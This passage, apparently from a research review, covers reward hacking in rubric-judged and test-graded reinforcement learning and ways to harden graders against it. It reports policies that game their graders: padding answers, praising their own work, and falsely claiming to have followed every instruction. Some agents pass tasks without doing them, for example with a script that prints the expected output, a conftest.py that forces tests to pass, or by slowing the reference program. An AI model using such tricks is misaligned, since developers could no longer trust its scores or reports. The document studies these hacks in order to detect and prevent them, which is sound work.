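These percentages are shares of all verdicts, so the 10.3% is not comparable to the 10% in the worked example, which was the chance that the judge credits an unmet criterion. That chance depends on how many criteria the answers fail. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model about 25% of the available credit. If the model's answers failed about 75% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 14% of the unmet criteria (10.3/75) and wrongly rejected about 27% of the met ones (6.8/25). At the start of training, the weak judge was therefore probably more likely to reject a met criterion than to credit an unmet one.

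During training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge with the panel every 25 steps on 300 test prompts. They wanted to know how much of the credit that the policy had just gained was false. The exploitation rate is

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N(t)\,U(t)}{\sum w\,N(t)}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and $U(t)$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Suppose the policy has gained credit for four criteria with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 2. The exploitation rate is then 5/12, or 42%.

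With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned more genuine credit, but with the weak judge their false share in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

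The rate can rise without the policy exploiting the judge more. If a judge's verdict on a borderline criterion flips back and forth, the criterion counts as newly credited each time the verdict returns to "met". Once real improvement slows, these cases make up a larger share of the new credit. But the panel's scores also suggest exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Random errors at the rates estimated above would leave Youden's index near 0.6, which predicts slower learning but no decline in the panel's score.

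### What the judges wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented.

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
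|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Warns about liver damage and about alcohol | A warning about liver damage only |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States a maximum of 4 g in 24 hours | "Stay within the limit on the packet" |
| Matching the subject but not the claim | 29.4% | Says to wait at least four hours between doses | "Space your doses out sensibly" |

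In nearly a third of all cases, the judge accepted one required part and overlooked another, although it was instructed to require every part. The policy then gets full credit for partial work and would earn no more reward by doing the rest.

The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions. The team concludes that the failures come from the difficulty of applying rubrics, not from weaknesses specific to one model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI made both training judges and one OpenAI model described every failure.

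### Checks against physicians and other experts

The team also tested its medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which the team did not use in training, and GPT-4.1 applied them. The starting model scored 0.214. With the weak training judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper's text gives this loss as 25% of the gain, but its published scores give 19%. With the strong judge, the model reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Training with the strong judge on model-written rubrics therefore also produced answers that scored higher on physicians' rubrics.

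A further comparison used medical and science experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. Against these verdicts, panel members reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81, and the strong training judge scored 0.80. The weak judge scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. This gap of four to six points gave little indication of how differently the training runs would turn out.

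The experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, but a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also report that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A unanimous panel of three may therefore share the training judge's error, and the exploitation rate excludes any false credit that even one panel member also gives.

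Each configuration ran only once. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Li and colleagues in which five of ten runs against a judge collapsed, though the runs differed only in their random seed. The large gap between the weak and strong judges appeared in both fields, and the rising exploitation rate appeared at all three model sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. It could more easily explain small differences between peaks.

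### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

The next test concerned the rubric layer. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and the same model before training, and had the panel compare their answers to 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel rated general quality without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The average ratings without a rubric, from 1 to 7, were as follows:

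| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rating instructions made the judges more likely to prefer the untrained model. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that standard, but no doctors took part in the comparison, and a neutral instruction might have produced a smaller majority.

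About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including specific content. During training, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The team compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so that hard prompts wouldn't be mistaken for bad answers. Answers that met more inclusion criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20).

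However, the number of these criteria an answer met had almost no correlation with the proportion of its claims that were wrong. Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The rating scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, so an answer twice as long with the same error rate gets a lower mark. Four false statements may well be worse for a patient than two, but the lower mark does not mean that the model had become less accurate per claim.

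All of this evidence about the mechanism is correlational. Training might have lengthened the answers for some other reason, and the length might have caused both the extra credit and the extra errors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, but did not run, an experiment that could test this by training the same model again with less weight on inclusion or more penalties for errors.

Judgments made with and without the rubric conflicted less often on HealthBench prompts. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained one when judging without it on 33% of these prompts, compared with 70% of the original prompts. The overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. The physicians' rubrics contain more penalties, which may explain part of the difference, but the answers also grew less on these prompts. The policy was trained on model-written rubrics,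 so the comparison doesn't show what training on physicians' rubrics would do.

### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's habits the policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a habit of their own choosing. Their system, CHERRL, published in June 2026, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

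$$R_{\text{biased}}=R_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the biased score, while the researchers can also see the clean one. The four features they tried were certain words, a friendly closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid layout. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics, and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

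The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, defined as when the two scores had diverged and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. It also lists the model's final score on HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, on a separate instruction-following test. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3.

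| Training tasks | Rewarded feature | First exploited at step | Odds ratio | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

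The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. For both sets of tasks, the policy found a feature later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature appears mostly in good answers, rewarding good work also reinforces the feature. Six runs are too few to separate this from other explanations, such as how often the model wrote the feature to begin with. The team believes the two features the policy never exploited were too rare in their kind of task, which fits the finding of Lyu and colleagues.

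Four of the six policies ended with a lower test score than the model had before training. Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage on both sets of tasks. A developer who stopped checking for exploitation after 400 steps would have missed it.

A bonus of 0.5 is large for a rubric score that runs from 0 to 1, and most real biases are probably smaller. In one series, cutting the bonus to 0.3 delayed exploitation of certain words from step 91 to step 133, and raising it to 1 brought it forward to step 70. Weaker biases may therefore appear only in longer runs.

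Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores but not the clean scores. The agent compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed the search. In all six runs, it placed the start of exploitation within six steps of the researchers' own range. Each search cost about five cents. A simpler monitor, which examined each of a fixed set of steps separately, missed three of the six. The test covered one planted bias at a time, and most of the features were easy to recognise once someone looked for them.

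### Changing the rewarded criteria at every step

A shortcut earns the most reward when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026), by a team led from Scale AI, therefore calculates the reward at each step from a random subset of the prompt's criteria. It drops about 30% or 50% of them but keeps at least three. All rollouts on the same prompt lose the same criteria, because otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores from different rubrics. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

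Suppose a group contains two answers, and one is ahead only because it meets a single criterion worth 6 points. If the method drops each criterion half the time, that answer has an advantage of +1 on half the steps and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. If the answer is instead ahead on six criteria worth 1 point each, it loses its lead only when all six are dropped together, which happens on average once in 64 steps, so its average advantage is 0.98. Dropout therefore favours answers that are better in several ways over answers that lead because of a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer a related argument about noise in the reward, but call it an intuition and not an established mechanism.

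They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's model-written medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to different questions. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, and the science questions came from ResearchQA, which draws its questions and rubrics from survey articles. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's scores were:

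| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, and it reduced the later decline but did not prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge still gave credit where the stronger judge did not on 38% of all criteria, compared with 41.5% without dropout.

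The medical gains are also small compared with the differences between repeated runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the late medical score from 23.2 to 26.2, but the only repeat of that run scored 23.1. Nearly every other setting was run only once. The largest model's 7-point science gain is more convincing, though it also comes from single runs.

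Removing criteria at random works poorly if several reward almost the same thing. If two criteria both reward a warning about overdose and the method drops each half the time, both disappear on only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. Group dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the second of two pairs of runs, and ordinary dropout was 1.1 points ahead in the first.

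A criterion that protects people from serious harm should stay in the rubric on every training step. If a step dropped the penalty for dangerous amounts from the doctor's revised paracetamol rubric, the answer that contradicts its own safe limits would outscore the safe, concise one. The team suggests that some criteria could stay in permanently but did not test this. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria made the score late in training lower than it was with the full rubric, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained on each step.

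### A stopping signal that needs no judge

If real quality peaks before the reward does, a developer could stop training when quality peaks. But finding that peak with a panel requires three expensive models to grade hundreds of answers at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which depends only on the policy's own probabilities.

At each check, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds every token of those answers, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without it. The gap is the average difference between the two logarithms:

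$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

If the policy typically gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean the policy writes the same way without the rubric as with it. Training should move the gap toward zero as long as the policy is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. If the policy is learning to raise the judge's score in some other way, its answers move away from those it would write with the rubric, and the gap stops shrinking.

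This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. When the untrained medical model could see the criteria, the panel scored its answers 0.75, twice the best score it reached without them during training with the weak judge. The score for answers written with the rubric also stayed high throughout training.

In each of the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stalled or reversed midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly to the end. In weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best value would have left the panel score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak. Stopping at the training judge's highest score would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below, so stopping late did only modest harm in these runs.

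The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it is measured against answers that follow the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, but at that point the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without a rubric.

### What stronger judges, dropout and early stopping leave in place

The stronger judge made the largest difference in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Training with it produced a peak HealthBench gain about a third larger than training with the weak judge did. It also reduced the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.26 points to 0.95, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric. But a developer has to pay for the judge on every rollout. The stronger judge in the dropout experiments cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

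A more accurate judge isn't always harder to exploit, either. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges that scored 0.979 and 0.933 for accuracy on a fixed set of maths answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the less accurate judge in one run and the more accurate judge in all three, because it was more likely to accept the strings that the policies sometimes wrote.

Stopping training early may help more than dropout if a developer can tell when to stop. The largest model in the dropout experiments peaked at 67.5 in science with the full rubric, but averaged 57.4 late in training with half the criteria dropped. Dropout is more useful when a developer has no reliable stopping signal, or has to keep training because other skills are still improving. Stopping early also can't recover the gains that a stronger judge would have produced. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293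 on HealthBench at step 200, when the model trained with the strong judge had already reached 0.303 and was still improving.

None of the experiments combined a strong judge with dropout and a stopping rule, so nobody knows how far their benefits add up. All three leave the content of the rubric unchanged. Under the doctor's first paracetamol rubric, the dangerous answer would still get full marks on any random selection of the criteria and at any point in training. To prevent this, the doctor has to add the dose to the rubric, either before or during training.

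## Finding grader errors before training

Grader errors are easiest to fix before any policy has trained on them. A vendor can find many of them by running the grader on answers already known to be right or wrong, and the developer can repeat these checks when the vendor delivers a batch. Published evidence on such checks comes from programming contests, public benchmarks and model-written rubrics, not from contractors' training tasks.

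### Four checks on a delivered task

For the hotel-booking bug, the vendor would first run the tests on the untouched repository, where the tests for the bug should fail. If they pass, either they don't test the bug or the engineer packaged the wrong version. The vendor would then apply the contractor's fix, after which every test should pass. A failure here usually means that the environment is missing something, such as a software library, or that a test expects the wrong value.

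*The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that turns GitHub pull requests into training tasks. The pipeline runs both checks automatically, and an AI agent repairs graders that fail either one. The Qwen Team warns that a grader can pass both checks and still not match the prompt. For example, the pylint tests that require the name `get_annotation` would pass both checks but reject a correct fix that uses another name.

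The next check is to grade submissions known to be wrong. The vendor has already tested the unchanged booking code, which is all an empty submission would test, so near misses are more useful. One might always give February 28 days, and another might work only for the dates in the bug report. If either passes, the contractor needs to add a test. For a rubric, the wrong answers could include an empty one, a copy of the prompt, and a long answer with a dangerous error. How they rank against acceptable answers matters more than their scores. For example, the revised paracetamol rubric gives an empty answer 0.5, which does no harm under GRPO as long as every acceptable answer scores higher.

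Finally, someone who has seen neither the fix nor the tests solves the task from the prompt alone, and a reviewer confirms that the solution works before the grader scores it. If the grader then rejects it, the tests probably require something that the prompt leaves out. A single solution can miss such a fault. If the tests reject 30% of correct solutions, one correct solution has a 70% chance of passing, and three independent ones have a 34% chance of all passing. Language models can write more solutions cheaply, but a reviewer should read the record of each attempt in case the model copied a leaked fix.

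| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched starting state fails | Tests that ignore the bug, wrong version of the code | Tests that fail for an irrelevant reason |
| The reference solution passes | Broken environment, wrong expected values | Mistakes shared by the solution and the tests, unstated requirements |
| Wrong and empty answers fail | Missing tests or criteria, loose wording | Wrong answers that nobody tried |
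| A blind correct solution passes | Unstated names and formats, missing facts | Weak tests, strictness that the solution happens not to trigger |

An AI reviewer that reads the prompt and tests can add to these checks but not replace them. The Qwen Team built one that also explores the repository and runs commands, and measured its agreement with human labels using F1. When given worked examples and the reference solution, the reviewer scored 91 out of 100 on whether the prompt was clear but only 81 on whether the tests matched the prompt.

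### Generating more tests

A contractor can think of only so many near misses, so researchers have models write additional tests. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, did this for human-written contest problems that came with thousands of human submissions, each labelled correct or incorrect. A model read the problem and one correct solution, then wrote up to ten programs per problem, each generating 15 test inputs. The team took the expected outputs from the human solutions rather than the model, and kept a set of inputs only if at least two solutions gave identical outputs on all 15.

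The new tests caught many wrong programs, but they also rejected programs that had counted as correct:

| | Wrong programs accepted: before | After | Correct programs accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One difficult problem | 20.28% | 3.00% | 100% | 80.52% |
| Average of 257 problems | 8.27% | 2.11% | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The average acceptance rate for correct programs minus that for wrong ones (Youden's index) fell from 0.92 to 0.88. That would make the change a net loss if all the labels were right, but some of the programs labelled correct contained bugs that the old tests had missed. On one problem, a 7-point drop came from a valid test that exposed real errors. Chambon and colleagues also inspected the difficult problem in the table by hand and kept it because its original tests seemed to have missed many subtleties.

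On other problems, the new tests were faulty. Some inputs were so large that correct programs ran out of time, and others broke the problem's rules. A problem can also have several correct outputs, and a test that stores only one will reject the others. The team therefore removed a generated test if more than 20% of the correct programs timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different output, but it capped the number of tests removed per problem. It discarded the whole problem if more than 25% of the correct programs still failed or more than 5% of the wrong ones still passed. This filtering removed 22% of the 3,928 problems, leaving 3,061.

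Test generation can also fail on the problems that most need new tests. It produced no usable tests for 43 of 300 sampled problems. In a smaller sample of 50, ten problems got no new tests, and the old tests for four of those ten accepted more than 5% of wrong programs.

Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group, whose tests target nearly correct programs, also tried to reduce the harm from bad tests. They chose faulty programs that passed some but not all of the original tests and kept one for each pattern of failures. They then selected about 200 tests per problem that caught different groups of these programs. Some of the selected tests would still reject correct code, so the researchers gave partial credit. A program earned 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passed.

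A correct program that fails one faulty test out of 200 therefore earns about 0.1, hardly more than a bad program earns. Partial credit matters mainly when no rollout passes every test, because programs that pass more tests then still gain an advantage. Adding partial credit raised the trained model's LiveCodeBench score from 67.8% to 68.4%, a small gain compared with that from the new tests.

### Attacking one wrong program at a time

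In programming contests, competitors can "hack" a rival's program by finding a legal input on which it fails. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the same to submissions that a dataset's tests had wrongly accepted. The model could run the target program on small inputs to check for suspected bugs before writing a full test.

Before attacking, the model looked for errors in two programs that help with grading. The validator decides whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and the checker decides whether an output is right when a problem has more than one right answer. The model tested the validator with illegal inputs and unusual legal ones, and the checker with plausible wrong answers and unusual right ones. Human experts had to repair the programs for fewer than 5% of the problems, mostly hard ones.

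On problems with a single right output, the share of wrong submissions that the tests rejected rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the share of correct ones they accepted barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.9%. Results were similar on problems that needed a checker. The tests raised the rejection rate for correct programs much less than the unfiltered tests of Chambon and colleagues did, probably because the repaired validator removed illegal inputs first. But the model wrote its tests against particular wrong submissions in the same dataset, so the improvement might be smaller on mistakes it hadn't seen. A vendor with a new task would also have no archive of wrong submissions and would need to collect some from models first.

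### Hacker–fixer loops

For tasks in which a model runs commands and edits files, a wrong submission may not attempt the work at all. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks from public benchmarks without solving them. The models couldn't see the graders, which benchmark builders had mostly written by hand, but they passed 323 tasks (16%) this way. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. A model passed by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

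Fixing one such fault often leaves others, so the team used models in three alternating roles. The hacker tries to pass without doing the task and may read the grader's code. The fixer changes the grader to reject the successful attack. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

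On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, the team replaced the solver with the reference solution to save money. The success rate of publicly known attacks fell from 62% to 0%, but the final grader also rejected 100% of honest attempts by a strong model, up from 2%. The fixer had blocked a standard function for loading custom code, even though the task's instructions demonstrated it. The reference solution didn't use that function, so it kept passing. After the loop, the team showed the fixer the rejected solutions and had it relax the grader. Acceptance returned to 98%, and the known attacks still failed. The second of the four acceptance checks therefore missed an error that a blind solution would have caught.

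With a model as solver on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the results were less dramatic. The success rate of a stronger model's attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks based on known exploits fell from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. For example, on a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test of intermediate calculations that also rejected legitimate changes to the method. Some tasks can't be repaired this way. One asked for a file to be securely overwritten, but the grader can't distinguish that from ordinary deletion from inside the task's container.

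In October 2026, an overlapping team tried to reduce the loss of honest solutions. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each grader to a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task should produce. Each repair then had to pass a review, accept a stored collection of legitimate solutions, and accept a new solution by a model that had seen neither the grader nor the reference. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the attacking and repairing on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then tested the results:

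| Version of the grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when Opus 5 can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair after up to 15 attacks, unchecked | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| One repair after up to 15 attacks, checked | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attacks and checked repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

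With a single repair, the checks preserved honest solutions but also blocked some useful changes, so more attacks got through. Repeating the cycle stopped more attacks than either single repair and lowered the honest pass rate by only about two points. Luna could already solve these tasks, and the team had legitimate solutions to replay. On tasks too hard for the checking model, a vendor would have to pay people for those solutions.

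### Attacking a rubric

A model can also test a rubric by looking for bad answers that earn full marks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues did this with rubrics written by language models, so their results don't show how well it would work on experts' rubrics. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks, a separate model checks that the defect is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. The padded answer with the dangerous dose would be a successful attack on the doctor's first paracetamol rubric.

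A repairing model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model judges that the new criteria penalize the defect and keep the other valid requirements. The attacker then targets the revised rubric, and the cycle runs for up to seven rounds. It might reveal that the doctor's rewritten rubric lacks a criterion on alcohol.

The team measured rubric quality on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. After the attacks and repairs, this rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. On one group of prompts, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

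Writing out the bad answers was important. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy reached just 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets of pairs it was lower than with the unrevised rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise good answers. A reviewer who lists objections to a rubric may therefore help less than one who submits an answer that exploits it.

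The team also trained three small models on about 2,000 prompts, using rubrics from each of several methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjusted for length or style, though some leads were small. On one model, a competing method won more comparisons than the repaired rubrics, but only when the scoring did not adjust for length, which suggests its rubrics had rewarded padding.

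A repair can meet the conditions for acceptance and still leave the rubric faulty. The bad answer has to fail only one criterion, and all criteria count equally, so it could still earn 80% under a five-criterion rubric. The loop also doesn't grade a known good answer with the revised rubric, as a blind solution would require. If the model that confirms defects wrongly classifies 4 g of paracetamol a day as too much for a healthy adult, the repaired rubric could penalise correct advice. A vendor could guard against this by having a second doctor answer the question and checking that her answer still scores well.

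### How far to trust a clean result

When an attack fails, either the grader is sound or the attacker wasn't good enough. Shi and colleagues could tell which because they knew every program they attacked was wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 found a failing input for 64.8% of the programs and Qwen3-32B for 23.6%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B found one for 10.0%, so a vendor that used only that setting would have missed nine in ten of these errors.

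Testing can also miss an exploit because it makes too few attempts. An exploit that works in 1% of attempts has a 97% chance of not appearing in three. If a policy in training finds it equally often, 400 rollouts on the task would produce it at least once with 98% probability, and the update would then reinforce it. Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on 201 of the 295 tasks it had previously exploited without hints. Some of those tasks may still be exploitable, since an attack that works one time in five fails three times in a row about half the time.

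Giving the attacker the grader's code partly makes up for a lack of skill. On one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues' hacker read that the score was the reference program's running time divided by its own, so it slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 attempts without the code found this trick. Even after repeated repairs, a strong model that can read the grader still usually finds an exploit (63.1% in the table). A policy normally can't read the grader, but it can learn about it from thousands of rewards, so the 12.1% rate for attacks without the code may understate the risk during training.

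Testing only for known exploits has a further weakness, because a checking model trained on them could miss most new ones, even with clues. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit in deliberately faulty graders for coding problems, then tested them on 13 other kinds. The problem descriptions included clues to each exploit. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones.

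The same experiment shows why a policy may become more likely to exploit a grader's errors during training. Even when not asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS used the new kinds in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. The fine-tuning used examples, not rewards, and Qwen models learned to hack only very slowly in the group's reinforcement learning runs. But a policy that learns to hack on one faulty task may also exploit kinds of errors that no checker has tested for.

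Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker model of the same generation as the policy will tend to find the same exploits. The best attacker would then be a recent version of the policy, with access to the grader's code. A vendor usually can't test the grader this way because the developer hasn't released the model, so the developer has to run the test and repeat it as the policy improves.

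## Patching graders after reward hacks appear in training

A policy attempts a task far more times than any tester can, so training exposes errors that earlier checks missed. The developer then has to repair the grader during the run. This may be one reason why a hack-resistant grader takes many rounds of revision, as a founder told Barber and Denain.

### From a suspicious score to a changed grader

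Suppose the policy's pass rate on the hotel-booking bug and similar tasks climbs from 30% to 85% within fifty training steps, while its score on a separate set of coding problems doesn't change. An engineer reads some passing rollouts and notices that the policy now adds a file called `conftest.py`, which the test program pytest loads automatically. The added file makes every test report success.

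She changes the grader so that it deletes such files before running the tests, then regrades a few hundred stored rollouts. Rollouts that relied on them should now fail, and legitimate repairs should still pass. If so, she restarts training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), either the latest one or one from before the trick became common.

The usual warning sign of a reward hack is a gap between the reward and another score, such as accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward was still rising at step 1302 while accuracy was falling. The reward combined points for desirable behaviour with points for a correct answer, and the policy earned the behaviour points without getting more answers right.

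For rubrics, a widening gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores is the same warning sign. Yang and colleagues also tracked the training reward in their dropout experiments, because a fix can shrink the gap just by slowing learning.

### What the vendor can do without seeing the run

The vendor sees neither the scores nor the rollouts, so it can't start this process. It can still help with some of the steps:

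| Step | What it requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the suspicious rise | Scores from the training run | Developer |
| Find the trick | Rollouts | Developer, or contractors who receive a sample |
| Trace it to the grader | Rollouts, task files, knowledge of the subject | Developer, often with an expert |
| Change the grader | Task files, knowledge of the subject | Developer or vendor |
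| Check the change | Stored rollouts and known good answers | Developer, with new answers from the vendor |
| Resume training | Checkpoints | Developer |

The engineer needs no outside help with `conftest.py`. But if a policy training on the paracetamol rubric starts to calculate doses from body weight, she may not know whether this is a loophole or sensible practice. The doctor who wrote the rubric could tell her, but the vendor may have closed the project by then. Asking the doctor would also mean showing an outsider the output of an unreleased model.

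If the vendor sold the task to several developers, the others keep the faulty version until somebody reports the error to the vendor. A developer may have little reason to report it, since the fix would also help its competitors.

### Criteria against self-praise

In 2025, two teams reported that policies trained on rubrics learned to praise their own answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that an answer might, for example, describe its own advice as the most relevant, and the judge would then often accept that it was relevant. The team responded with defence criteria, which are rubric lines that target a known hack.

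*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that the policy added claims that it had followed all the instructions. The researchers added two criteria to the rubric for every prompt. One requires a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete.

The patch was strict because the policy earned a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing either new criterion cancelled the whole reward. The same patch could fail under a weighted sum. With equal weights, a boast that persuades the judge to credit two unmet criteria raises the reward even if it fails the criterion against boasting.

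He and colleagues say that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they describe the effect only qualitatively and give no rate of hacking before or after the change. The policy had tended to write overlong answers or add misleading remarks, and its answers became more coherent and relevant with the new criteria.

The team also retrained the judge, a task contractors could help with without seeing the whole training run. Annotators from the data vendor Surge marked each criterion as met or not met and explained why. Training on these verdicts raised the judge's F1 agreement with human graders from 0.515 to 0.728, and the team found the retrained judge harder to exploit. The policy's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that gain reflects the whole method, not the two criteria alone. Experts wrote the benchmark's rubrics, while a model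 trained on expert-written rubrics generated the ones used in training.

Applying the same criteria to every prompt can also penalise good work. If a user asks the model to critique its own answer in detail, a response that does so may fail the criterion against self-evaluation. The judge would then reward only responses that ignore part of the request.

### How many rollouts someone has to read

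If a hack appears in a share $h$ of a task's rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen rollouts is

$$P(\text{seen})=1-(1-h)^n$$

| Share of rollouts with the hack | Reading 5 | Reading 20 | Reading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
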